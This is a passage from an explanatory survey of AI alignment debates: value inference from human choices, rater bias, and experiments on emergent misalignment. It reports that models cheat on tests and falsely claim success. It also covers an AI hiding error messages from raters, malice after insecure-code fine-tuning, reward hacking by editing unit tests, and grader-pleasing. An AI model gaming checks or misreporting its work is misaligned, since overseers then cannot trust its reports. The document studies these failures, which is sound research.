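The evidence from existing models is weaker than the argument. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. These failures show that models sometimes try to appear successful instead of reporting failure, but people caught them, and the argument is about errors that nobody catches. Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI research "could" contain more errors than human research after review.

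The two papers' claims could also both be true. Burns and colleagues say that developers can postpone a theory of human values. Bowkis and colleagues reply that developers need reliable judgements about research, which is a different human problem. They suggest choosing and training judges carefully and designing better interfaces, but they think human judgement is too limited for these measures to be enough. Their main hopes are scalable oversight and a better understanding of how training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones. They propose tests with non-experts on problems that experts can already solve, so studies of people would be part of their research programme, but not most of it.

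### What a choice leaves out

Those who think alignment requires understanding people question whether an AI that learns from people's choices, or obeys their orders, would serve them well. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are a poor stand-in for values, because a recorded preference leaves out the person's reasons and because two options may involve values that the person can't put on a single scale. They would instead align an AI with norms that suit its role, such as general assistant, and that the people affected have agreed on.

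A student with homework due tomorrow may well prefer a tutor who hands over the answer to one who asks what the student has tried so far, and a rater who compares the two replies quickly may agree. A norm for tutors would favour the one who asks. Großmann cites a related proposal by Keswani and colleagues that an AI should follow how a person weighs reasons as well as predict what they choose. If one rater rejects an answer because it is rude and another because it is false, the record of their choices is the same.

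The best reply to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is that norms don't remove the need for preference data. Somebody has to judge whether an answer fits the norm for tutors, and the easiest way to collect that judgement is to show a rater two answers and ask which fits better. InstructGPT's raters already followed written instructions about helpfulness and truthfulness. On this reading, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have shown that developers should ask raters a better question, which is a smaller change than giving up on preferences. That still leaves open who should write the norms, and a general assistant may have to act as tutor, editor and confidant for the same person on the same day.

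### Obeying people who are wrong

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about alignment for many years, disputes the idea that an obedient AI would be safe. He argues that people's judgement works tolerably well in conditions close to those they are used to, but a capable AI will put them in unfamiliar conditions and then act on what they say there. The AI can therefore try to do what people want and still pass on their errors or make them worse.

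This could happen without the AI intending any harm. It might offer people new options that are like video games or social media but much harder to resist. While looking for ways to improve the world, it might find outcomes that appeal to people only because of a flaw in how they evaluate things, much as a slightly altered picture can fool an image classifier. Someone might ask it for moral arguments and receive ones that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

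Defenders of intent alignment can answer that people also want not to be fooled, so an AI that is trying to help them would warn them about their likely mistakes and help them think more carefully. Even with only a rough idea of someone's preferences, the AI might help them deliberate better than they would alone.

That answer assumes that people have good preferences about how to deliberate. Perhaps deliberation goes well partly because people can't do whatever they like to their own minds. Someone might wish to become 100% certain that God exists before thinking about anything else. At present they can't, and further thought may persuade them that the wish was a bad idea. An obedient AI with the right technology could grant the wish, and the further thought would never happen. To know when to refuse, the AI would need some account of the difference between helping a person think and interfering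 with their thinking, which an instruction to do what the person wants doesn't provide.

Dai's argument identifies a failure that would remain even if researchers fully achieved what Christiano asked for, though experiments would have to establish whether such errors would be common or serious. The argument also applies to the plan to automate research. If a superhuman researcher has to settle questions about values along the way, the people who asked for the answer may be unable to tell whether it is right.

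### Human development as a worked example

Alex Turner, Quintin Pope and some others have a different reason for studying people. Human beings regularly come to care about things outside themselves, such as their children, their friends and sometimes animals, and they do so largely by learning during their own lives. This learning is the only process available to study that produces minds with roughly the kind of values alignment researchers want. Turner complains that researchers tend to dismiss human minds as a pile of evolutionary hacks. Pope works on shard theory, which Filan (2023) describes in the introduction to an interview with him as a perspective that focuses on the similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime.

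This is an argument for studying people to answer the technical question. Finding out how a child comes to care about a sibling would teach a researcher something about how training gives a mind an aim, but not necessarily about which aims an AI should have.

Critics doubt that the way evolution gave people their values is reliable enough to copy in AI. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people invented contraceptives and abuse opiates. People also behave well partly because they live among others of roughly equal power who can punish them. The same method might not make an AI behave well if it were too powerful for anyone to punish, and developers may get only one attempt.

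In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that evolution is a poor comparison for AI training. Evolution worked on the genome, which shapes a person's learning only indirectly, while developers train the AI system directly and can penalise it for misbehaving. The contraceptives example shows that people don't share evolution's "aim", but it doesn't show that they fail to acquire lasting values as they grow up, which is the process Turner and Pope want to explain.

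The point about power is harder to answer. Nobody has observed a human with superintelligent abilities, so the human example doesn't cover the case that worries people most. Copying human motives may also be unnecessary. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, suggests in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AIs with alien motives might still be reliable enough for real use, even in situations their training didn't cover. He adds that depending on this with AIs smarter than people would be extremely dangerous. Human development is worth studying for ideas about training methods, but so far it gives more reason for hope than support for any particular method.

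### Two views that reject the choice

Travis LaCroix, in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats alignment as a problem of delegation. Handing a task to an AI can go wrong because the system's formal objective misses what people want, because they can't see or check what it is doing, or because they want different things from one another. Progress on one of these problems doesn't guarantee progress on the others. For example, a system could serve a company perfectly, and the company could be able to inspect it fully, but the system could still harm the public.

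LaCroix thinks it makes no sense to call a complex system aligned without saying for whom, since a system can be aligned for one group and misaligned for another. This makes alignment a matter of governance, because somebody has to decide whose aims count, how much misalignment is tolerable and who may object, and has to revisit those decisions as the system and its uses change.

Großmann's main example is predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen so that police can go there. The software learns from arrests, which reflect where police have been at least as much as where crime occurs. More patrols lead to more arrests, which lead to more patrols. Better data would not necessarily break this loop. He cites a study by Ensign and colleagues that found the loop could keep escalating even when police accurately recorded crime wherever they went, because they recorded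 nothing elsewhere.

LaCroix expects alignment to become harder as systems grow more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. He presents this as a claim about the structure of the problem, not a theorem. He contrasts chatbots with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which had a narrow target and few people with a direct stake in it.

LaCroix's account is least convincing on the failure that most worries the technical camp, in which training leaves a model with an aim that nobody programmed. He says that an AI has no values of its own because people program its objective. He classes this kind of failure as a lack of information, since the people in charge can't see what the model has learned. But if they could see it, they would still have to change it, and a procedure for hearing objections wouldn't do that. Governance can decide what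 a model should aim at and who gets a say, but it can't give the model that aim. This is a good reason to read the framework as LaCroix describes it, as a complement to technical work.

Großmann, a computer scientist at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, makes a more sweeping argument in three steps. He first argues that alignment has no stable target, because people's values differ, change over time and may change in response to AI itself. Second, he argues that even if the target were fixed, nobody could guarantee that a complex AI would meet it everywhere. He draws on proofs that checking a system for all possible inputs is intractable or impossible in general, and he points out that a system that fails once in a million uses will fail a thousand times in a billion.

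The last step of Großmann's argument is that society could come to harm even if every AI were perfectly aligned. In one study he cites, teams of AI agents built from models trained on Anthropic's written principles met business goals better than single agents did, but scored worse on ethics. AI can also make ordinary actions so easy that their volume overwhelms institutions. A public body that can read hundreds of comments on a proposal may not cope with hundreds of thousands, even if every comment is polite and legal. Großmann concludes that governments and companies should spend money now on making institutions more resilient, rather than wait for a solution to alignment that may never come.

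Much of the second step depends on asking for a guarantee. The proofs concern the worst case, and Großmann accepts that they don't rule out checking a particular, restricted system. Regulators certify aircraft without a proof that covers every possible flight. Großmann answers that rare failures accumulate and can spread from one AI to another. This is a serious reason to want very low failure rates, but it doesn't show that developers can't reach them. He also notes that the studies of groups don't establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

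Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling answer the first step by accepting that people's values conflict and proposing to align AI with principles produced by a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but says it moves the difficulty to defining a fair process. That is true, though the change may still be progress, because societies with deep moral disagreements have long experience of handling them through courts, elections and committees.

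The surviving part of Großmann's case is the claim that aligning each model would not by itself make its effects on society good. This supports studying people, but mainly how they act in police forces, public bodies and markets. Experiments on how raters compare two answers will provide little evidence about that.

### A security problem or a search

How much these human errors matter depends on how much error alignment can tolerate. Geoffrey Irving, now chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and a co-author of the Bowkis and Voudouris papers, described two extreme possibilities in October 2025. In the world he calls Adversaria, alignment is a security problem. Capable systems find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant, so a safeguard has to hold in the worst case, and a partial solution may do harm by creating false confidence. In Basinland, alignment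 is a search for good training outcomes. If developers get a model close enough to good behaviour, further training and help from other AIs will bring it the rest of the way, and several imperfect methods can work in combination.

Irving doesn't know which world we live in, and each would call for different research on people. In Adversaria, an AI under pressure to win raters' approval could learn to produce the cases they get wrong, so it would be little comfort that they are right 95% of the time. Researchers would have to look for the worst mistakes people can be led into, as security testers look for holes in software. In Basinland, average accuracy would matter a great deal because scattered errors would do little damage. It would be more important to find out whether raters share a bias that pushes every model in the same direction.

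Developers have automated much of the feedback, but people are still involved. As Irving points out, researchers still spot-check data and outputs, and their biases enter the system when they do.

Some researchers in 2026 think that current methods may be enough, or nearly enough. Bowkis and colleagues cite a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the suggestion that reinforcement learning on a widening range of mostly checkable tasks will also make models good at tasks that nobody can check. One apparent example is that models already write well, although good writing has no exact definition. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognise good writing when they see it, so the models had reliable feedback to learn from. The optimists therefore lack a clear example of models learning a skill where human judges are systematically wrong. Such an example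 would be hard to recognise, because the judges would mark right answers as mistakes. Researchers can avoid this problem only by choosing questions that experts or later events have already settled.

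## Formal results on inferring values from human choices

When neither experts nor later events have settled a question, developers have to infer people's preferences from their choices. Researchers call the general problem inverse reinforcement learning, which means starting from behaviour and looking for a reward that would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. RLHF is closely related to the inverse problem, with a rater's choices between answers as the behaviour.

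Even a perfectly rational person's choices are consistent with more than one set of rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the best course of action unchanged, so nobody can tell from the person's actions which set is right. This ambiguity is harmless because an AI would do the same thing under either set. People's mistakes create a more serious ambiguity.

### What behaviour leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair. The reward $R$ is what the person wants. The planner $p$ turns wants into actions, and it contains all the person's skill, biases and blind spots. Together they produce the person's behaviour $\pi$:

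$$p(R)=\pi$$

An observer sees only a person's behaviour, $\pi$, and has to recover their reward function, $R$. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour. Their one-line proof uses a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward is. Watching for longer doesn't help, because they already assume that the observer can predict what the person will do in every situation.

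Take a person who eats cake every night.

| Explanation | Reward | Planner | What a helpful AI would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes cake and chooses well | 1 for eating cake, 0 for not | Picks the action with the highest reward | Supply cake |
| Hates cake and chooses perversely | −1 for eating cake, 0 for not | Picks the action with the lowest reward | Keep cake away |
| Acts from habit | 0 for everything | Eats cake whatever the reward | Nothing in particular |

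All three explanations predict that the person will choose cake tomorrow. Asking the person would not settle which is right, because an answer is also behaviour, and a sufficiently perverse planner would produce false answers. To believe the answer, the observer has to assume that people mostly mean what they say.

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Any explanation that reproduces the behaviour must contain enough information to describe it, and the three in the table contain hardly anything more, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. A friend of the cake eater would say that she enjoys cake, would rather be healthy, and gives in when she is tired. That explanation is longer, so simplicity counts against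 it. Simplicity also can't separate the friend's explanation from its mirror image, in which the woman wants the opposite of all this and is just as bad at getting it, because the mirror image takes only a few more symbols to write down.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove their results about the crude explanations and the mirror image for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer, because a full account of a person would have to include many quirks. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their argument is plausible, and the mirror image is a problem even if the argument is wrong.

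They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which no amount of observed behaviour can supply. Looking inside the person might help. In their example, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want the money and think, based on the odds, that she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could find out by reading the code, provided its labels meant what they seemed to mean. With a human brain, someone would first have to work out the labels.

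### A rater who likes flattery

Working systems get around the theorem by assuming a planner. RLHF usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which Ouyang and colleagues used to fit their reward model. Bradley–Terry describes a rater who tends to pick the better answer and errs at random, more often when the answers are close. Collecting many comparisons averages out random errors but doesn't remove systematic ones.

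Suppose that answer B is better than answer A by 0.3. An unbiased rater would pick B about 57% of the time. But A flatters the reader, and this adds 0.8 to its appeal. To the rater, A's score $r_A$ now exceeds B's score $r_B$ by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5}}\approx 0.62$$

A reward model fitted to these choices will score A about 0.5 above B, when it should score A 0.3 below B. More data makes the wrong ranking more likely and gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. With ten comparisons, B still has about a 13% chance of winning a majority by luck, but with a hundred the chance is below 1%. A hundred comparisons put A's lead between roughly 0.1 and 0.9, and ten thousand put it between 0.46 and 0.54. Reinforcement learning will then train the assistant to favor a little flattery over a real improvement of 0.3.

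This is a practical case of the cake problem. A rater who values flattery at 0.8, and would still value it after careful thought, makes the same choices as a rater whom flattery misleads to the same degree. Developers can measure the 0.8 by comparing answers that differ only in flattery, and experiments on raters have measured biases of this kind. But somebody still has to decide whether to treat the 0.8 as a mistake and subtract it, or as a preference the AI should satisfy.

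### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters a lot whether a small error in the model causes a small error in the inferred goal. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one about this.

The discouraging result applies to tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model of the person, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose true goal is very far from the one the observer would infer. The squared error in the inferred goal can exceed half its maximum possible value. Hong and colleagues construct such a person by altering the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data,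 and they consider this too contrived to be likely in practice.

For the encouraging result they assume that choices respond to goals in an orderly way. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making chocolate more rewarding should never lead them to choose vanilla. With $\theta^*$ for the true goal, $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred one and $c$ for the strength of this orderliness, they prove that

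$$\text{average of }\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\times(\text{error in the model of the person})$$

The model's error is the average gap between how the person acts and how the model predicts they will act, measured by a standard statistic called KL divergence. Halving that gap halves the bound, so better psychology would lead to better inference. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the assumption fails.

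They also tested the idea on Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Ten people played, and many crashed because they didn't allow for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then tried to infer the pad's position using models of the player that ranged from near-perfect play to the imitation itself. The inferred position became steadily more accurate as the model became more human. Some improvement was guaranteed, because the final model was the one that had generated the behaviour. More informatively, no small error in the model caused a sudden large error in the inferred position. However, the unknown goal in this test was a single number, which is much simpler than human values.

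Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow the goal to be any reward function, and their results are much worse. One concerns the discount factor $\gamma$, the amount by which a person marks down a reward for each step they have to wait. Give every situation $s$ an arbitrary score $\Phi(s)$, and each time the person moves from $s$ to $s'$, add to the reward

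$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

This works like a loan that the person repays at exactly their own rate of interest. The payments cancel over time, so the person behaves as before, and an observer can't tell whether the loan exists. If the observer has the right $\gamma$, the loan doesn't change what the AI should do. If the observer's $\gamma$ is slightly wrong, the payments no longer cancel, and because the loan can be any size, the remainder can outweigh everything the person cares about. On Skalse and Abate's scale, where opposite goals are 1 apart, the error can reach about 0.5, roughly the distance to an unrelated goal. They prove the same for slight errors about how the world responds to the person's actions.

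People almost certainly violate the usual assumption that they discount future rewards by a fixed factor $\gamma$ per time step. Many would rather have \$110 in 31 days than \$100 in 30 days, but would take \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow. No single value of $\gamma$ produces both choices.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Hong and colleagues assume that only one goal fits the data, which rules out the invisible loans, while Skalse and Abate consider the worst case over all possible goals. So how much the observer already knows about what people might want determines whether a small mistake about them does great harm. Neither paper shows how likely a disaster is with real people and a realistic range of goals.

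Two earlier papers show more concretely what can go wrong. In simulations with short-sighted agents, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that mistaking the agents' irrationality for random error did far more harm than the irrationality itself. An agent who can see only the nearest prize goes to it, and an observer who makes this mistake concludes that the agent thinks it about as good as the distant one. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers a robot that is wrong about which options a person had. If a shopper couldn't properly assess a cheaper product and the robot doesn't know this, it will infer that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot moves towards the opposite of the true goal, although some mistakes about the options do much less harm than others.

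### Learning the biases as well

Researchers who can't list every human bias might hope to learn the biases from data along with the goals. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A good explanation is that the student, like most people, underestimated how long the work would take. An AI with the wrong explanation might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

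Shah and colleagues simulated twelve kinds of agent moving around small grid worlds to collect rewards. Some were perfectly rational, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, with and without random errors. A neural network had to infer each agent's rewards. The researchers then measured how much true reward a planner would collect by acting on the inferred rewards.

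| What the network assumed or learned | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that the agent was perfectly rational | 67% |
| Assumed that the agent was rational with random errors | 80% |
| Learned the agent's biases from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned biases and rewards together, starting from a near-rational agent | 86% |
| Learned biases and rewards together, starting from nothing | 3% |

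The last two rows demonstrate Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem on a small scale. Without a starting assumption about the agent, the network can't distinguish an agent who pursues a goal from one who wants the opposite and fails to get it. Assuming that the agent is roughly competent raised the score from 3% to 86%, and the network could learn the details itself.

Shah and colleagues tested only simulated agents in very simple worlds, and they assumed that an agent has the same biases in every task, which they call a strong assumption. When the agent was perfectly rational, an exact planning method recovered 98% of the reward and the neural network 87%, because the network planned only approximately. They thought this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, and recommended a middle course between learning everything and assuming everything. The loss may matter less now that neural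 networks are much better at planning, but the theorem implies that a network needs a starting point however well it plans.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters who judge well may also be wrong because they can't see what the AI did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, start from the favourable case where a rater sees everything and follows the Bradley–Terry model. Unlimited comparisons then determine the total value of every course of action, apart from a constant that makes no difference, and therefore the best way for the AI to act.

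Suppose an AI agent installs software, and the rater sees only a log. The agent can add a short command that hides error messages. A rater who sees a clean log doesn't know whether the agent hid a failure or never attempted the installation. If the rater isn't suspicious enough, hiding errors earns a higher score than an honest attempt that might fail visibly. Lang and colleagues prove that in such settings, even with unlimited data, RLHF favours whatever looks best to the rater.

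They identify two ways the resulting behaviour can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the AI makes its work look better than it is. In overjustification, it gives up too much to prove that its work is good, like a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on what they did last week and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. If what happened fully determines what the rater sees, then an AI that seems best to the rater but isn't must do at least one of the two.

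Developers could try to correct for this by modelling what the rater believes. This sometimes works, but not in the software example, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent used the command to hide errors. The rater's choices reveal only the average value of the two cases. If the rater thinks them equally likely and the average is 4, the true values could be 4 for both, 8 for the honest installation and 0 for the other, or 0 for the honest installation and 8 for the other. An AI that settled on the last pair would learn to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the rater.

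Lang and colleagues also prove that when no ambiguity of this kind remains, small errors about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. In three of four tests with simulated raters, allowing for what the rater couldn't see led to the best AI behaviour, though they attribute one of those three results to luck. They assume throughout that raters err only at random given what they believe, which they consider optimistic.

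This failure supports both views. Correcting for the rater's beliefs requires studying people, but the most direct remedy is technical, either showing the rater more or finding a way to make the AI reveal what it knows.

### The rater as a narrow channel

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats the rater as a communication channel, like a telephone line that can carry only so much information per second. What the person wants, $U$, becomes an internal judgement, $H$, which becomes feedback, $Y$:

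$$U\to H\to Y$$

People simplify a question to think about it and then press one of two buttons, and each step loses information. Cao assumes that each step has a limited capacity, that the learner sees only the feedback and the public context, and that each piece of feedback passes through the two steps independently of the others. The smaller of the two capacities, $C$ bits, limits how much the feedback can reveal about what the person wants.

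Next, suppose that the person might want any of $M$ equally likely things, that the context gives no clue which, and that they are different enough for an action that suits one to be bad for all the others. If a right action costs 0 and a wrong one costs 1, Cao's main theorem becomes

$$\text{average error}\;\ge\;1-\frac{C+1}{\log_2 M}$$

With 1,024 possible targets, $\log_2 M$ is 10. If the feedback carries 4 bits, the learner must be wrong at least half the time, whatever algorithm it uses. The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, and Cao concludes that more labels alone can't get past the limit.

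That conclusion assumes that the learner gets only one piece of feedback about each target before moving on to a new one. If a person wants the same thing for a week and gives feedback three times, the three pieces can together carry up to 12 bits, which is enough to remove the limit in this example. So the theorem applies better to an assistant that has to guess a stranger's wish from a single click than to a company that collects thousands of judgements about the same stable values. Repetition would not help if each piece of feedback contained the same error, as with the flattered raters.

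Cao also derives an upper limit on the error that depends on the same capacity, but it is less useful. When we substitute capacity for the quantity it bounds, the upper limit exceeds 1 for any capacity above about 3 bits, and an error can't exceed 1 anyway. Cao suggests that sycophancy arises when a model has learned all it can about what people want and begins to fit the quirks of the channel. That interpretation is reasonable but untested in the paper, and nobody can apply the formula to a real rater until someone measures the rater's capacity.

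### Goals that the AI can change

All of these results assume that the person has one set of values to find. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's evaluations depend on their preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the AI's actions can change.

The main example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. Bob rates this at −100 at first, but at +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. An AI that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each step after that, so its total score from converting him is positive from the third step onwards. Scoring everything by Bob's original views would prevent this, but it creates other problems. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy.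 The AI pushes him into it, he comes to hate the life, and the AI keeps him there because he originally wanted it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define what the AI should maximise.

| Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | Can lock in old views or pursue an ambition the person has come to hate |
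| The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their views, and can still allow unwanted influence |
| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves the natural course of their views unchanged | Often allows the AI to do almost nothing |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable, and can still reward clickbait |
| One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
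| Every version the person might become, all of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | May leave inaction as the only option |

They think that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to the first row. Standard RLHF is closer to the second, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may have already persuaded them. These matches are somewhat simplified, and the examples show what an objective would reward, not what existing products do.

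The numbers in Bob's case could equally describe a child who dreads music lessons but, after a few of them, would be sorry to stop. Most people would approve of that influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story can change our judgement while the mathematics stays the same, so it may be impossible to determine the right objective from the formal structure alone. Perfect information about what Bob wants at every moment wouldn't be enough either. They remain cautiously optimistic because people can help friends whose wishes change without a general theory of how to do it. Combining the preferences of many people raises similar problems, although in that case the AI doesn't usually create the people whose preferences it counts.

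### How much developers have to assume

One reply to the pessimistic theorems is that weak assumptions may be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is no reason for despair. It rules out relying on a preference for simplicity alone, but many sets of assumptions are stronger than that and still far short of a complete psychology. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, assuming that the agent was roughly competent went most of the way toward inferring its values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) used a more structured model, which allowed for false beliefs and temptation and inferred these together with the agent's preferences from a few actions. The researchers then asked people to explain the same actions. When several explanations fitted, the model captured the range that people offered.

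It is harder to say how weak an assumption can safely be. Competence is a good assumption for someone crossing a grid but a poor one for someone comparing two long legal arguments. A rater who judges most things correctly but consistently favors flattery also counts as "roughly competent", so the assumption does not remove the 0.8.

The other reply is that language models have already learned a great deal about people. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and that these judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions that they didn't get from behaviour alone. Text is full of these judgements. A model trained on millions of descriptions of people giving in to cake will give little weight to the idea that they hate it. This fits Barnett's observation that GPT-4 could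 already give sensible answers about what people value, and it makes the crude explanations in the cake table much less of a practical threat than they were in 2017.

The theorem still holds for a model trained on human text, because the model gets its assumptions from the people who wrote the text. Those people don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in different ways, and in which people disagreed about what rationality required and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. These differences hardly matter for a choice about cake, but they may decide whether someone who has come round to a new view is judged to have learned something or been misled. A model trained on everyone's text will have absorbed a mixture of these assumptions that nobody chose.

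Algorithms that learn only from behaviour will therefore always need some assumption about people, however much they improve. This gives some, but limited, support to the view that alignment requires understanding people. The theorems don't establish who must supply the assumption or how detailed it must be. It could come from a psychologist who has measured how raters err, an engineer who specifies that people usually know what they are doing, or a language model that has learned it from books. How detailed it must be depends on how large and how consistent people's errors are in the tasks developers give them, which only experiments can show.

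## Experiments on models whose intended behaviour nobody disputed

Some AI systems learn the wrong behaviour even when it is obvious what people want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite two older examples. A reinforcement learning agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right through the level instead. A program meant to detect pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Both did well in training, even though neither had learned the intended task.

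Failures like these are the strongest evidence for the technical view. Under the two-part test, they would still occur if developers knew exactly what people want, but would disappear if developers could control exactly what a model learns. Several teams have since produced comparable failures in language models, often by deliberately altering the models.

### Insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model a little further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for help with programming, each answered with code that contained a security hole, without comment or warning.

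As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. But when asked harmless questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it also sometimes asserted that AIs should enslave humans, gave dangerous or illegal advice, or praised Nazi ideology. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. On a set of eight questions, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

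Betley and colleagues trained other models for comparison. One learned from secure code. Another learned from the same insecure code, but in its examples the user had asked for security holes, for instance to teach a class. Neither became broadly misaligned, so insecure code alone can't explain the result. The researchers suspect that the apparent intent matters. An assistant that slips a security hole into a stranger's program looks malicious, and training on such examples may strengthen malice in general.

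A model trained instead to comply with harmful requests did so but showed no broad malice, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests.

This is a technical failure by the two-part test. The researchers knew that users don't want an assistant that favours enslaving them, so better knowledge of people would not have prevented it. With perfect control over the model, they would have made it write insecure code and left the rest of its behaviour unchanged.

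Simple technical fixes may not be enough either. The researchers tested an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, after every ten steps of training to see whether they could stop once it had learned the task but before its behaviour got worse. They found no clean stopping point. The effect also appeared in a version that had never been trained to act as an assistant, so that training can't be the only cause.

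The experiment is far from normal practice, though. Every example in the main dataset was harmful, and later work that Betley and colleagues cite found that the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure. Further training on a few good examples reduced the effect considerably. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers accept that their eight questions may not predict practical harm. Most follow-up studies used data at least partly written by AI. One that used incorrect answers written by people found broad misalignment, but the model also gave incoherent replies.

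The result shows that researchers can't yet predict what a model will learn from a given set of examples. It doesn't show that ordinary assistants are close to turning malicious. Betley and colleagues say the result surprised even people in the field.

### Cheating on coding tasks

Developers can easily reward cheating without meaning to, though they are unlikely to fill a dataset with sabotage by accident. When a model learns to program through reinforcement learning, its score usually comes from unit tests, short programs that check whether the code works. If the model can edit the tests, it can pass them without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking.

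A 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, linked this kind of cheating to the broad misbehaviour that followed training on insecure code. In Højmark and colleagues' summary, rewarding a model for behaviour its developers did not intend can lead to emergent misalignment. They suggest that the model comes to treat the approval of the grader, meaning whatever process scores its output, as a separate target from doing the task.

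Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy, and it is consistent with what Betley and colleagues found with their classroom version. Developers word the training prompt so that it asks for the cheat. The model still cheats in training, but the gap between what developers intend and what they reward is smaller, and less of the misbehaviour spreads. Højmark and colleagues add that the method can have undesirable effects on behaviour elsewhere.

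The two-part test gives a less clear answer here. Developers knew they wanted working code, so they didn't cause the cheating by misunderstanding people. But a model that learned exactly what the tests rewarded would also cheat, so perfect control would help only if it covered the written instructions as well as the score. The cheating comes from a badly built test. The later effect of this habit, learned on programming tasks, on unrelated conversations is a technical failure of the same kind as the insecure-code result.

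### Pleasing the grader

A model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever earns a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the models apart, researchers have to separate what the grader rewards from what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this by changing what models had learned about their graders.

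The researchers wrote descriptions of two imaginary worlds and had a language model expand each into about 4,600 documents, such as style guides, news articles and transcripts of company meetings. In one world, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code with single quotation marks, while OpenAI's leadership wants double ones. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The choice doesn't affect how Python code runs.

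The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set of documents and gave both copies the same programming tasks. If the copies' habits differ in the direction of the preferences the documents attribute to the grader, the researchers call the model reward-seeking. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never show an AI acting on those preferences, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

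The researchers set the two parties' preferences in conflict because an earlier version of the experiment, which described one party's preference at a time, had failed. Models inferred that the other parties shared that preference, so the researchers could not tell whose preference the models were following. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would also have been unreliable, since a capable model may recognise a test and do what it expects the tester to want.

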